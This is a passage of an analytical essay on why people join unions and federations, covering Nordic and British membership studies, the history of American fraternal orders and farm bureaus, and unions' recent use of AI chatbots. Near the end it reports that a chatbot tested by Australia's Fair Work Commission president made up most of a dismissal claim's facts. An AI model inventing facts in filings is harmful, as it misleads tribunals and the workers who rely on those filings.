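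Teachers seem to have reacted more to press coverage of accusations than to the accusations themselves. In the few years and regions with records of accusations, the number of accusations did not predict membership once Murphy controlled for press coverage.

Murphy attributes 45% of the growth in membership over the period to the increased sense of threat. Density rose by 12.5 points among secondary teachers and 8.5 among primary teachers, so the threat would explain roughly four to six points. This does not explain why three-quarters of teachers already belonged when the growth began. In Murphy's survey of 176 teachers, 85% cited support against accusations as a main reason for joining, and 56% cited better terms and conditions. National data also suggest that at least one teacher in ten belonged to a union but did not believe unions affected teachers' pay.

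Murphy telephoned Britain's five largest insurers every year from 2011 to 2016, and none sold a comparable policy. One likely reason is that an insurer offering only legal cover would attract the teachers most likely to need it, whereas the unions also have many low-risk members who joined for other reasons. The other likely reason is that a teacher can have a union representative at the school's internal hearing but cannot hire a lawyer for it. An insurer therefore cannot sell representation at the hearing, and neither can the maker of an AI assistant, even if the software prepares the teacher's defence well.

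### How much membership these benefits explain

The Norwegian and British studies measure the behaviour of people who were close to indifferent about union membership. A tax saving of 800 kroner changed the choice of about one private-sector worker in twenty, and the rest would have made the same choice either way. Some of those who did not respond may value the union's legal help so much that they would pay double for it, and others may belong out of conviction. Researchers cannot distinguish these two groups by looking at responses to small changes in price.

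Large changes to the insurance benefit come closer to showing how much union membership depended on it. In Sweden and Finland, where roughly eight in ten employees were members, such changes lowered membership by an estimated six to eight percentage points or so, a little under a tenth of all members. The gap between Sweden and Norway would imply a share of more than a third. The true share of Nordic membership that depended on the insurance probably lies between these figures, because the changes within each country removed only part of the benefit and existing members are slow to leave. Most of the effect may come as older members retire and their replacements never join, which takes a working lifetime.

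Social norms could make the eventual effect even larger. Barth and colleagues describe a model by the economist Alison Booth in which workers join partly to protect their reputation among colleagues. Staying out is embarrassing where nearly everyone belongs. Once a cheaper fund or a higher fee has led some people to leave, staying out becomes more normal, and others who never cared about the price may follow. A comparison over a few years will miss most of this effect. The Norwegian method would miss part of it however long the comparison ran, because workers whose dues barely changed may still copy colleagues whose dues did.

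Industrial change accounts for much of the decline in union membership that fees and benefits do not explain. British unions had 13.2 million members in 1979 and 7.9 million twenty years later. The government outlawed compulsory membership during those years, but heavy industry also shrank, and the two effects cannot be separated using national totals. In the United States, union density in most private industries declined gradually at a similar rate whether or not a state had just adopted a right-to-work law. Voluntary dues therefore seem to explain very little of the fall in private-sector density to 5.9%.

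An employer's attitude can raise or lower union membership. EPI's *Union membership rose in 2025*, a press release from a think tank with close ties to American unions, reports that union density among federal employees rose from 29.9% to 31.1% that year, the largest annual increase since 2011. Federal employees have never had to pay a union, and in 2025 the administration was cancelling many of their contracts, so the benefits of membership were, if anything, shrinking. Some employees may have joined because they felt under attack. But many people left federal jobs that year, and if they were less likely to be members than those who stayed, density would have risen even if nobody had joined.

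Private employers' resistance more often stops a union from forming. None of these studies can measure that, because they all observe unions that already had staff, contracts and a way to collect dues. *6 Policies Proved To Increase Union Membership*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank that favours unions, recommends both the Ghent system and public help with dues. It also states that half of American workers would like to join a union. Most of them work in places that have no union, and the first people to propose one there may risk their jobs.

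## The historical record of mass membership federations

The historical record, unlike the studies of union fees and benefits, shows how a few organizers used letters, railways and paper ledgers to build associations of hundreds of thousands of people.

Skocpol, Ganz and Munson (2000), in *A Nation of Organizers*, searched directories and histories for every American voluntary association, apart from churches and political parties, that had ever enrolled at least 1% of the country's adults (or 1% of men or of women, if it admitted only one sex). They found 58 and studied the 46 that had grown that large before the 1940s, including the Red Cross, the American Federation of Labor, the American Bowling Congress and the Ku Klux Klan. More than three-quarters of the 46 had passed the threshold before 1920.

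Thirty-four of the associations had local chapters, state bodies and a national centre, with elected representatives linking the levels. Six, including the Elks, had only local chapters and a national centre. Four had tiers of some other kind, and two never had a national centre.

In 28 of the 46 associations (61%), the founders set out to build a national association from the start. Only six (13%) began as mergers of existing groups. Another nine began with one city or state in mind, and three were American outposts of foreign societies. Some of this information comes from the associations' official histories, which may credit founders with more foresight than they had. Still, the record suggests that software that helps neighbours find each other may not be enough to start a federation, because most of these associations began with someone who had a national plan and then looked for local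 members.

The federations reached into towns of every size. Skocpol and colleagues classified the groups listed in 26 city directories from around 1910. The share that belonged to a regional or national federation ranged from 63% in Boston to 94.5% in Rome, Georgia, and averaged 78%. These figures include churches and unions, most of which belong to some wider body almost by definition. However, Skocpol (1997), in *Building Community Top-down or Bottom-up?*, reported that among fraternal lodges alone, at least three-quarters belonged to federations. These lodges were the local branches of societies whose members performed rituals together and helped each other in hard times.

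### How the Odd Fellows spread

The Independent Order of Odd Fellows became the model for hundreds of later associations. English workingmen brought this fraternal society to the east coast of the United States, and in 1819 one of them, Thomas Wildey, opened a lodge in Baltimore. Other ports had lodges with English charters too, but none of them had authority over the rest.

In the 1820s, the Baltimore members divided their small organization into three levels. They kept the original lodge, set up a Grand Lodge of Maryland above it, and then created a separate Grand Lodge of the United States. Wildey travelled to other states and told lodges there that they could form their own state grand lodge and send representatives to national meetings in Baltimore, without taking orders from the Marylanders. This helped Baltimore outmanoeuvre the New York City lodges, which had ambitions of their own.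 The new constitution borrowed its structure and some of its wording from the US Constitution, which was already familiar. According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Fraternal Lodges Supply Health Benefits*, the order attracted more than 6,000 members in four states in roughly its first decade.

Members who wanted a new lodge petitioned for a charter, which allowed them to use the order's name and ritual. This was somewhat like a franchise, except that the lodges elected the national body. In 1834 seven members petitioned for a charter in St. Louis, a frontier town of about 7,000 people. One of them came from England and the others from Kentucky, Pennsylvania and Maryland. By the time the lodge opened, all but one had disappeared, and other members took their places. The national body gave the job of opening the lodge to a Baltimore member who was about to move to Illinois. A year later it had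 115 members.

The standard ritual helped strangers do this, because men from different states already knew how to run a meeting and which officers to elect. Members of such orders also carried cards that admitted them to lodges elsewhere. This selective incentive was valuable to a young man looking for work in a new town, and it became more valuable with every lodge that opened. A rival order with lower dues but few lodges could not easily match it.

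Members elected their lodge's officers and sent representatives to the state body, which sent representatives to the national body. Part of the dues also went to the state and national bodies. Skocpol, in *Voice and Inequality* (2004), put the number of officers and committee leaders at 12 to 18 per chapter, and the largest federations had 15,000 to 17,000 chapters. One federation could therefore need 180,000 to 300,000 volunteers to fill these positions each year.

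The founding of a lodge of the Knights of Pythias, another fraternal order, shows which parts of organizing were difficult. David Royal, a member from Delaware, arrived in Minneapolis in 1869 and found a job building railway cars. Over the winter he persuaded 13 workmates to join a new lodge. He wrote to the order's national leader, who sent forms and instructions, and then told him that another member had just moved to the city with the same idea. The two made contact by letter and opened the lodge in July 1870. An AI assistant could have introduced them and filled in the forms within minutes, but it might have helped Royal much less with persuading his workmates.

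Federations often set up state bodies before they had many members. Skocpol and colleagues had dates for 30 of the 34 three-tier associations. Eleven of these had organized in at least 60% of the states before they enrolled 1% of adults, and about half reached both marks at around the same time. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which campaigned against alcohol, reached 60% of the states by the early 1880s but did not enroll 1% of women until the late 1910s.

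Skocpol and colleagues think the state level mattered because it rewarded recruiters. A state officer had a title, credit for new chapters, a share of the dues and the prospect of national office. In Olson's terms, these were selective incentives for organizers. The timing fits this explanation but does not prove it, because an energetic national leader might have both set up the state bodies and attracted the members.

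### What kept chapters alive

Early temperance societies tried several structures. The leaders of the American Temperance Society ran it from the top, and it became a publishing and lobbying office as its popular appeal faded. The local groups of the Washingtonian movement of the 1840s had few rules and no state or national bodies, and they did not outlast the first wave of enthusiasm. The Sons of Temperance, founded in 1842, and the Independent Order of Good Templars, founded in 1851, lasted much longer. Both combined temperance work with lodge rituals and elected bodies at every level.

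In 1881 the leader of the Good Templars said the order needed local, state and national bodies because the liquor trade had strong organizations at each of those levels. This is an example of the contest model, with a federation trying to act as a single body at every level where its rival already did.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of federation, because the Sons of Temperance also gave its members social benefits. It also depends on judging how each association worked in practice, since an association can have three tiers on paper and still be run by its head office. Skocpol and colleagues count the American Temperance Society among the 34 federations, although they describe it as too top-down to keep its following.

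A list of very large associations also leaves out the failures. Hundreds of smaller associations copied the same structure, and if failed associations had state bodies as often as successful ones, the structure would not explain success. Some very large associations also failed. The Farmers' Alliances, for example, had all three tiers and enrolled more than 1% of adults, but Olson lists them among the farm organizations that collapsed within a few years.

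The survival of local groups is better evidence. Skocpol and colleagues traced groups in eight small cities, using four directories per city from about 1890 to 1920. They counted a group as stable if it appeared in three consecutive directories or in the last two. The table gives the average across the cities.

| Type of group | Stable |
|---|---|
| Churches | 79% |
| Chapters of the largest federations | 60% |
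| Chapters of smaller federations | 30% |
| Unions | 24% |
| Local groups with no federation | 19% |

The 60% figure overstates the benefit of federation, because federations become very large partly by keeping their chapters alive. A fairer comparison is between chapters of the smaller federations and unaffiliated groups. The chapters did better in six of the eight cities, but the average advantage was only 11 percentage points. Unions did badly partly because they broke up after lost strikes, and partly because the directories listed them inconsistently.

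Larger federations were a kind of insurance for their chapters as well as their members. In a slump, state or national officers might let a chapter keep some of the dues it owed. If a chapter's hall burned down, they appealed to other chapters for money. The Fraternal Order of Eagles also asked strong lodges to look after weak neighbours.

Gamm and Putnam (1999), in *The Growth of Voluntary Associations in America, 1840–1940*, had drawn a different conclusion from the same 26 cities. They found more groups per person in the smaller cities and outside the East, and argued that associations formed most easily in small, slow-growing and fairly homogeneous communities. On this view, familiarity among neighbours mattered more than travelling organizers. Skocpol and colleagues replied that groups in the smallest cities were the most likely to belong to a federation.

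Both could be right, since an outsider can bring a charter to a town, but a lodge needs members who trust each other if it is to keep meeting for thirty years. A directory can show that a lodge belonged to a federation, but not who had the idea for the lodge. Nebraska offers some more direct evidence. An account from the 1890s estimated that more than two-thirds of the 70 clubs in the state's federation of women's clubs would never have formed without the federation, though the account appeared in a history that celebrated the club movement.

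### Sick pay, doctors and funerals

An Odd Fellow too ill to work could claim $3 to $6 a week from his lodge, at a time when many labourers earned about a dollar a day. The Eagles later offered something closer to health insurance. According to FEE, a free-market think tank, a member paid a dollar a year for basic medical care, including minor surgery, for himself and his immediate family. The plan, which medical societies resented, did not cover childbirth, venereal disease or anything caused by drink.

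Lodges had an advantage over insurance companies in providing sick pay. A company has trouble telling who is too ill to work, but lodge members visited the sick, which was kind and also made it difficult to cheat. Many associations also gave their members a funeral, and some provided a headstone or a plot in their own cemetery. An insurance company could pay for a funeral, but a lodge could also bring mourners who had known the dead member.

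Benefits could also crowd out an order's other purposes. A 1901 article reproduced by History Matters, a teaching website, described a battle in many orders between "fraternalism and commercialism". The author warned that an order that paid too much attention to its benefits became an insurance company that was fraternal only in appearance. Skocpol and colleagues report that hundreds of insurance orders came and went between 1880 and 1920. Many failed, and the more successful ones tended to merge or become ordinary insurance companies after 1910.

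The usual explanation for the decline of fraternal sick pay is that commercial insurers, and then the government, undercut the lodges by offering something better, so members no longer needed the lodge. Emery, in *From Defining Characteristic to Vitiation of Principle* (2006), questions this account, which assumes that the lodges' insurance was inferior. The Finnish unemployment fund is a clearer case of undercutting, because the rival there sold practically the same insurance.

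Benefits run by chapters can also hinder federation. Around 1860, many American union leaders opposed local sick pay because it raised dues and because local unions protected their funds by making newcomers wait before they could claim. A printer or moulder who moved to another city might have to start the wait again. The leaders wanted membership to carry over from city to city, as it did for the Odd Fellows.

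### The Grange and the Farm Bureau

Farmers were the largest occupational group in the early United States, but Olson found no lasting farm organization of any importance before the Civil War. The first was the Grange, which a group of federal clerks started in 1867. It grew very fast, partly because local granges set up cooperatives to buy supplies and sell crops, but it had become insignificant by the 1880s. A smaller Grange survived, mainly as a social organization that did a little quiet lobbying.

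The Farm Bureau, which became the largest American farm organization, started with government help. From 1914, the federal government shared the cost of county agents, who taught farmers new methods. Many states would pay for an agent only if the county's farmers formed an association, which became known as a farm bureau. Agents often had to keep the association going or lose their jobs. In 1919 the bureaus combined into the American Farm Bureau Federation. Members received technical publications and got the agent's help first, while nonmembers usually got it last or not at all.

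By 1921 the Federation had 466,000 members. Critics objected that the public was subsidizing a lobby, and a new agreement stopped county agents from recruiting members or collecting dues. Membership fell to 163,000 by 1933, even though the Federation was winning laws that farmers liked. Olson attributed the decline to the weaker incentive to join. However, farm prices were low for much of this period and collapsed towards the end, so many farmers may have been unable to afford the dues.

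Illinois is a better test. Its Farm Bureau owned insurance companies, some of which sold only to members. It also ran cooperatives that sold supplies to anyone but generally paid their annual dividend, a refund based on how much the customer had bought, only to members. Suppose a farmer spent $3,000 on feed and fuel, the dividend was 3%, and dues were $15. A member would get back $90, or $75 after dues. In 1925 the Illinois bureau had a tenth fewer members than the one in Iowa, which Olson considered the most comparable state. By 1933 it had twice as many as Iowa's, although both states' farmers had been through the same slump.

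Bureaus in other states copied the system. Olson, writing in 1965, reported that national membership rose to 444,000 in 1940 and 1,275,000 in 1947, and had exceeded 1.5 million since 1953. Higher farm incomes during the Second World War must have contributed. The Federation's research director read a draft of Olson's account and thought parts of it were mistaken or misleading, but Olson did not say which parts.

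The Farm Bureau's businesses had some protection against undercutting. Cooperatives received favourable tax treatment, and rural drivers probably had fewer accidents, which made them cheaper to insure. Olson thought an association would need special advantages like these in a competitive market. The newer National Farmers Organization tried to manage without such businesses and advertised that it insured farmers' incomes instead of their cars. It had great trouble recruiting, and its attempts to raise prices by keeping crops off the market had failed by the time Olson wrote.

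### Leaders who do not depend on their members

In Illinois, the political organization held all the voting stock in the businesses, so the farmers who were their customers could not take control of them. This protected the lobby's income but also made its leaders less dependent on members' approval. Olson noted that the Farm Bureau seemed to grow fastest when its policies were least popular, judging by polls and elections.

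The sociologist Robert Michels had made a more general argument in 1911. He studied the German Social Democratic Party, which was committed to democracy, and concluded that a few leaders end up controlling any large organization, a tendency he called the iron law of oligarchy. Ordinary members lack the time and knowledge to run the organization, so they appoint officials. The officials learn how to run it, control the newspaper and the agenda, and become hard to replace. Because they depend on their posts for a living, they also avoid anything that might endanger the organization, including some of what its members joined to do.

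Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman described an exception in *Union Democracy* (1956). The International Typographical Union, which represented American printers, had two permanent parties that competed for national office, and members regularly voted incumbents out. Many printers worked at night and spent their free time together in clubs and sports leagues that the union's leaders did not control. There they could practise organizing and hear criticism of the officers. The large local unions were older than the national one and protected their independence. Printers also earned good wages, so an officer who lost an election could return to the trade without great hardship.

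One democratic union is enough to show that Michels's iron law of oligarchy has exceptions. But Lipset and colleagues chose the printers because they were so unusual, and most unions of the period had one ruling group that rarely lost elections. Their study suggests that an association that wants to stay democratic needs chapters with some money and social life of their own.

AI could weaken one of the advantages Michels described. A member with an AI assistant can understand a pension report or set of accounts that previously only officials had time to study. But officials would still decide which documents to release, and they could use AI to answer every critic individually.

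### From the post office to the mailing list

Cheap communication helped create the first federations. By the 1830s, the United States had a postal service much bigger than those of the European monarchies, and it reached remote frontier settlements. Newspapers travelled at subsidized rates. Temperance and antislavery societies used the mail to spread their messages, as did a national movement to close post offices on Sundays.

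Federations with chapters remained the dominant form of American association until the 1960s. Skocpol estimates that in 1955 the 20 largest had enough leadership posts for 3% to 5% of all adults. Nearly all the white fellowship associations excluded Black people, explicitly or otherwise, and most separated men from women. Black Americans built parallel federations, including their own order of Odd Fellows, which the Social Welfare History Project's *Reciprocal Aid Fraternalism and Early Social Welfare History* dates to 1843. Its women's branch followed in 1858.

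Exclusion complicates the historical case for federations, since strangers in St. Louis may have trusted each other partly because the order had kept out anyone they considered unlike themselves. But the Good Templars grew without such strict limits. They admitted women and Black members and elected some of them as leaders. A history of exclusion also became a disadvantage. In a 1997 survey that Skocpol cites, 90% of Americans said they would be very unlikely to join a group with a history of racial discrimination.

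From the mid-1960s, old federations shrank while professionally run groups multiplied. The number of national associations rose from about 6,000 in 1960 to 23,000 in 1990, but many of the new ones had no members, and many others had supporters who did not belong to a chapter. Earlier, Frances Willard had built the Woman's Christian Temperance Union by constantly travelling to recruit local organizers. Skocpol wrote in The American Prospect that John Gardner instead launched the campaign group Common Cause with a few large donations that paid for a mailing list.

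Skocpol attributes the shift to what leaders needed. Willard needed chapters because only local people could find members and collect their dues year after year. Once foundation grants and computerized mailings made it easier to raise money, leaders had little reason to recruit a mass membership or share control with chapters. They hired lawyers and lobbyists, who were more useful in Washington than volunteers. Supporters were left to send a cheque if they liked a group's work, and people who do so tend to be well educated and well off.

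Direct mail was only one cause of the change, and probably not the first. Skocpol also blames the Vietnam War, which divided men by class and age, and the growth of federal regulation, which gave professional lobbyists more to do. Women who had run associations took paid jobs instead. The affiliations that Massachusetts state senators reported give some idea of the timing. Until 1960, at least four-fifths belonged to fraternal, veterans' or similar associations. After 1965, fewer and fewer listed such memberships, a decline that began several years before Gardner founded Common Cause in 1970.

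Chapters remained useful even with mailing lists. The National Rifle Association, the National Right to Life Committee and the Christian Coalition both used the new fundraising methods and built large federations. Skocpol suggests that conservatives kept to the older form because they felt excluded from Washington and had less hope of winning through lawsuits and lobbying. AARP, which represents older Americans and offers its members insurance and discounts, grew to 35 million members largely through the mail. Selective incentives can evidently enrol millions of people without a strong network of chapters, although most of those people may never meet.

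### Email and social media

Email made mailing lists almost free to use. David Karpf described the results in *The MoveOn Effect* (2012), a study of American political groups that had developed online. MoveOn, a progressive group founded in 1998, had a few dozen staff and about five million people on its email list. It counted everyone on the list as a member, even if they had never paid. Staff tested different versions of an appeal on small samples and sent the most successful one to everybody else. Karpf argued that the internet had favoured a new kind of organization, with low overheads and a staff that could respond to the news within hours, rather than removing the need for organizations as some enthusiasts had predicted.

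Lance Bennett and Alexandra Segerberg went further in *The Logic of Connective Action* (2012), whose title alludes to Olson's. They argued that people on social media often contribute to a cause by expressing themselves, such as by sharing a personal story or a photograph from a march. Someone who enjoys this needs no other incentive, so free-riding matters less. Their examples included the Spanish protests of 2011, in which protesters filled squares in dozens of cities and kept parties and unions at a distance. The argument works well for quick, public contributions, but it does not explain who would pay dues or read a 200-page contract.

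Zeynep Tufekci's *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) compares recent protests with the 1963 March on Washington, whose organizers spent months arranging buses, food and a sound system. Through this work, they learned to make decisions together and showed politicians that they could do other difficult things. In Istanbul in 2013, protesters occupied Gezi Park within days, but they had no accepted way to choose negotiators or change tactics when the government responded. Tufekci does not claim that the protesters would have won with better organization, and the Turkish government might have cleared the park anyway.

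Federated groups survived these changes. McCarthy (2005), in *Persistence and change among nationally federated social movements*, estimated that about a quarter of local social movement groups in the United States around 2000 were affiliates of national ones. Most of those affiliates were trying to mobilize members. This qualifies Skocpol's account without contradicting it, because a count of local groups does not measure how many people belong to them. McCarthy's estimate is also not comparable with the 78% from the 1910 directories, because those included lodges, churches and every other kind of group.

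For *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), Hahrie Han compared active and less active chapters of two national associations, one for environmentalists and one for doctors, to find out why their activity differed so much. The less active chapters mostly tried to get as many people as possible to do something easy. The most active ones did this too, but they also gave volunteers real responsibility, put them in teams and coached them. Han compared only a few chapters, and good leaders may also be drawn to chapters that already have enthusiastic volunteers. Her field experiments gave some support to the idea that building relationships makes people more willing to act.

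### How far the precedent applies to AI

Each of these technologies made it cheaper to reach people, but the post helped federations grow, while direct mail helped groups without chapters replace them. The difference seems to come from what leaders still needed from members. The Odd Fellows could not open a lodge in St. Louis in 1834 without people there to run it, whereas Common Cause in 1970 mainly needed its members to send cheques.

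AI could reduce the need even for donors' cheques, because it replaces some staff work as well as postage. A founder with a small grant and a team of AI agents might produce research, lawsuits and lobbying that would have required 50,000 donors in 1990. If Skocpol is right about leaders' incentives, many leaders will not bother to recruit members. This would continue the trend of the past sixty years and is probably the safest prediction from the history.

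But chapters can use AI too, whereas direct mail gave an advantage only to the central office. Local volunteers lost influence partly because professionals knew more law and wrote better briefs, and a chapter with a good AI assistant can now do some of that work itself. It could also fill its posts more easily if being secretary took one hour a month instead of ten. No earlier technology did much to reduce local officers' workload, so there is little historical evidence of how chapters would respond.

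Making the job smaller may leave members with fewer skills. Members of the old federations learned to keep accounts, chair meetings and speak in public because somebody had to. If software keeps the accounts and drafts the speeches, fewer members will get that practice. But Han's active chapters developed leaders by giving them decisions to make and other people to look after, rather than clerical work, and a treasurer who no longer has to keep the ledger has more time for both.

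## Reports from unions and associations that use AI

Unions have mostly used AI for office work, such as handling routine questions, old case files and minutes. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, held a workshop on the subject through its technology project, TUC Digital Lab. According to the Lab's *How are unions using AI?*, most of the unions there were still testing tools, often because individual staff and workplace representatives had started using them on their own.

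No union appears to have published figures on whether an AI tool improved recruitment, retention or turnout. The published numbers cover how many people tried a tool and whether they liked it, and most come from whoever built or paid for it.

### Answering members' questions

One large project is at Local 503 of the Service Employees International Union, which represents public employees and care workers in Oregon. In *Now Open for Business*, John (2024) announced a chatbot that would answer questions from all 72,000 members about the union contract. The Workers Lab, the nonprofit that builds and sells the chatbot, states in *Technology for the Labor Movement* that the local introduced it to more than 400 worker leaders and that over 77% adopted it.

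That is about 310 people, or 0.4% of the membership. Worker leaders are probably more enthusiastic about union tools than other members. The Workers Lab does not define adoption, which could mean weekly use or opening the chatbot once. It reports that users were highly satisfied with the answers, but gives no figures on how many were correct or how much staff time the chatbot saved.

The British teachers' union NASUWT tried something more limited, a chatbot on one of its advice pages that replies only from text the union has already approved. Teachers can't phone during lessons, so their calls bunch up at lunchtime and after school. By answering simple questions at those times, the chatbot could shorten the queue for people with urgent ones. TUC Digital Lab notes that the project took a lot of work, partly because the developers had to build in some of an experienced adviser's ability to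 notice, for example, when someone asking about working hours is being bullied.

The National Domestic Workers Alliance, an American association of nannies, house cleaners and home care workers, built the assistant Ask Aya on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It helps users ask for a raise, request time off or write to an employer in English. Anthropic's *National Domestic Workers Alliance helps domestic workers advocate for better pay* reports a trial with 35 workers, in which 93% applied the advice, 61% felt they had more influence over their pay, 50% felt more prepared to resolve a conflict and 25% negotiated a raise.

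None of those four percentages is possible with 35 people, but all are possible with 28, so seven participants may not have answered the questions. In that case, a quarter would be seven people with a raise. That is still encouraging for workers who usually bargain alone. But the trial had no comparison group, and people who volunteer to test a negotiating tool may already be planning to negotiate.

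The Alliance's web page *Where workers get stronger together* lists access to Ask Aya among the benefits of joining, so the assistant is a selective incentive in Olson's sense. Domestic workers have no shared workplace where colleagues could press them to join, so a benefit they can use at home matters more. Nobody has reported how many joined because of it. Ask Aya has about 2,200 users, out of roughly 400,000 workers in the Alliance's wider community. In Anthropic's interview *Building dignity-driven AI*, the Alliance's leaders say they want it to reach a tenth of the country's 2.2 million domestic workers within 36 months, a hundredfold increase.

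A raise for one nanny is also a private benefit. If thousands of nannies in a city asked for raises, pay might rise even for those who didn't ask, but seven raises are far too few to test that.

### Grievances, contracts and minutes

When a member complains that an employer has broken the contract, a union officer has to find out what the contract says, what happened in similar cases and which deadlines apply. Dillon's *AI on the Union Side* describes how Local 1-2 of the Utility Workers Union of America, which has nearly 8,000 members, used AI to turn years of grievance files into standard records. Each record lists the dates, the contract articles cited, the supervisor involved and the terms of any settlement.

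An officer can then search for patterns that are hard to spot in paper files. Someone defending a member against a suspension might find that the same supervisor had suspended several others for things that went unpunished when colleagues elsewhere did them. Dillon, the union's executive vice president, gives no figures on whether the local now wins more cases or settles them faster.

The national union is also adding AI to its database of contracts, so that a local preparing to bargain can search a subject such as severance pay and compare what other locals have won. A local negotiating alone would have only its own past contracts. The federation also spreads tools among its locals. After officers of Local 1-2 and Local 18007 talked at a conference in 2025, Local 18007 began its own contract chatbot.

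UNITE HERE, which represents over 300,000 hotel and other service workers in North America, has a similar search tool for its negotiators. Four students designed it, according to Harvey Mudd College's *RAG-powered Union Contract Explorer* (2026). The program retrieves relevant passages from the contracts, and a language model then writes an answer that cites them, so negotiators can check the citations before relying on the answer in bargaining. The college has published no results from the tool's use in bargaining.

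TUC Digital Lab mentions a bot in another country that compares an employer's offer with the union's standard agreement. It also describes how Prospect, a British union for professionals, trialled Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Staff used it to write spreadsheet formulas and turn meeting recordings into minutes, but Prospect kept the assistant away from members until the union knew more about the risks.

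Dues collection has changed least. The Workers Lab built a membership portal for the United Farm Workers that simplifies registration and renewal, but the Lab does not describe it as using AI. Ordinary software can already take monthly payments, but persuading someone to start paying, or to resume after stopping, is harder.

### Training people to recruit

The British civil service union PCS used an AI chatbot to help its representatives practise asking colleagues to join the union. Representatives may learn how to do this on a course and then wait weeks for a chance to try it. The chatbot plays a fictional co-worker, then gives feedback based on the union's training materials. An odd reply does little harm because nobody is relying on the chatbot for advice about their rights.

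Nine representatives tried the prototype in individual interviews, and the developers gave each a shopping voucher for their time. TUC Digital Lab's *Augmenting union education with AI* reports that all nine saw value in the prototype, and most said they would find it useful themselves. One had social difficulties that made real conversations daunting and wanted more support after the course. The TUC was a partner in the project, and the vouchers may have made the representatives more polite about the prototype.

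The project did not measure whether practice led to more recruits, though this would be fairly easy to test. PCS could give the tool to a randomly chosen half of the representatives on its next courses and count how many colleagues each half signed up over six months. The test would need a few hundred representatives, because most recruit only a handful of people and chance variation would hide the tool's effect in a small group.

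TUC Digital Lab comes closest to making a claim about membership. In a notice for a June 2026 workshop, it credits marketing automation with supporting strong retention and growth in Australian unions. Marketing automation usually means scheduled messages, such as a welcome after joining or a reminder when a payment fails, and it need not involve AI. The notice gives no numbers and advertises a course on the technique.

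### What one local might save

Eric Blanc, a labour researcher who favours worker-led organizing, collected published estimates of what American unions spend to organize one new worker. They average between $2,020 and $4,012, with a midpoint of $3,016, according to *How to Scale-up Union Organizing*, a Social Policy extract from Blanc's 2025 book. Phenomenal World (2025) also gives about $3,000, but suggests that a union with a strong organizing department might spend closer to $1,000. That covers organizers' salaries, printed and digital materials, and office rent.

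These figures are plausible. Staff-heavy campaigns typically use one organizer for every 100 workers. If an organizer costs $100,000 a year including benefits, a year-long campaign costs $1,000 per worker. If half of all campaigns fail, the cost per worker organized is $2,000.

This example uses an invented union local, because no standard budget for one exists. The local has 5,000 members and ten staff, who each cost $100,000 a year. The staff spend 60% of their time on desk work that AI could in principle help with, and the rest in meetings, hearings and conversations. AI replaces a twelfth of the desk work in the low case, a third in the middle case (20% of all staff time) and two-thirds in the high case. Software, setup and checking cost $50,000 a year in every case.

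| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time replaced | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| Value of that time | $50,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Saving after AI costs | $0 | $150,000 | $350,000 |
| Workers organized if each costs $3,016 | 0 | 50 | 116 |
| Workers organized if each costs $290 | 0 | 517 | 1,207 |

In the middle case, the local saves $30 per member. It could pass this on as lower dues, but the Norwegian evidence suggests that a small cut in dues attracts few people. If it spent the money on organizing at the usual cost, it would add 50 workers, or 1% of its membership, each year. Retirements and closures could easily cancel that gain.

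A local would also have to turn the time it saves into money, or at least into useful blocks of time. Saving six minutes on one task and ten on another does not free anyone to work as an organizer. If the local could combine the hours, 20% of ten people's time would equal two full-time organizers, enough for campaigns among 200 workers.

The last row of the table is based on a much cheaper kind of campaign, in which workers organize each other. The Communications Workers of America trained workers to do this in the 1990s, and one drive among 1,800 technical and clerical employees cost $290 per worker in today's money. The Amazon Labor Union spent $14 per worker to win its election at a warehouse in New York. These figures make the method look cheaper than it is, because they come from successful drives, and winning an election costs much less than winning a contract. Still, the choice between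 staff-led and worker-led organizing changes the result about tenfold, while moving from the middle case to the high one only doubles it.

Unions have found ways to lower the cost of organizing without AI. In *The Emergency Workplace Organizing Committee*, Blanc describes a project that began in March 2020 with an online form. Any worker in the United States can fill it in, and a volunteer calls back within 72 hours. More than 1,000 people have volunteered, with 250 to 300 active at a time, and only a few staff work full-time. In 2023, the committee passed 65 campaigns, covering over 7,000 workers, to established unions. Blanc, who helped found the committee, acknowledges that most workers who contact it are already in or close to left-wing circles.

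AI would therefore save more by helping volunteers do an organizer's job than by helping organizers write memos. A worker with a chatbot to practise with and an assistant that answers questions about labour law could perhaps run the early stages of a campaign with an occasional call to a professional. But Blanc thinks volunteers come forward mainly because they believe in a project and have some control over it, which better software would not provide.

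Ordinary cost-cutting would add only modestly to the number of workers that American unions as a whole could organize. Blanc calculates that if unions spent 30% of their $13.4 billion in liquid assets on staff-led campaigns, they could organize about 1.33 million workers. If AI cut the cost by a fifth, they could organize about 1.67 million with the same money, a gain of roughly 0.2% of the workforce.

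### Free advice from other assistants

If people join unions partly for advice about problems at work, a general AI assistant that gives similar advice for free may weaken their reason to join. TUC Digital Lab raised this possibility and added that the advice might be convincing but wrong. There is now good evidence that many people ask AI about legal problems at work, but not that they do this instead of joining a union.

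Adam Hatcher, president of Australia's workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission, tested a popular chatbot by telling it he had just been dismissed. QLS Proctor's *Fair Work Commission president reveals perfect storm as AI funding cuts hit* (2026) quotes him as saying that he had an application ready to file in ten minutes and a witness statement one minute later. The chatbot asked for a few basic facts and made up the rest of the story.

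The Fair Work Commission expected its workload to grow by more than 70% in the three years to June 2026. Its *General Manager statement* (2026) reports that it received 44,039 applications in the first ten months of the 2025–26 financial year, almost as many as in the whole previous year. A growing share of applicants in dismissal cases had no lawyer or other representative. iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings* reports that Hatcher called it "the only reasonable inference" that AI is the main cause of the increase.

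The tribunal also commissioned a survey of applicants, about 40% of whom had used generative AI, according to Hall & Wilcox's *Fair Work Commission responds to surge in AI-generated claims* (2026). There are now 170 cases for every 100 three years earlier, and 40% of 170 is 68, nearly the whole increase of 70. So Hatcher could be right, but only if hardly any of the applicants who used AI would have filed without it. The survey also covered only some kinds of case.

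Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims* reports that claims to British employment tribunals also rose, by 39% in a year, and that the judges who lead the tribunals think AI is probably making claims more complex. Bringing a claim is free, and people who lose rarely have to pay the other side's costs. Danielle Parsons, an employment lawyer, replied that the tribunals' delays are older than generative AI and come mainly from years of underfunding. Parsons also thought AI could help workers who can't afford a lawyer.

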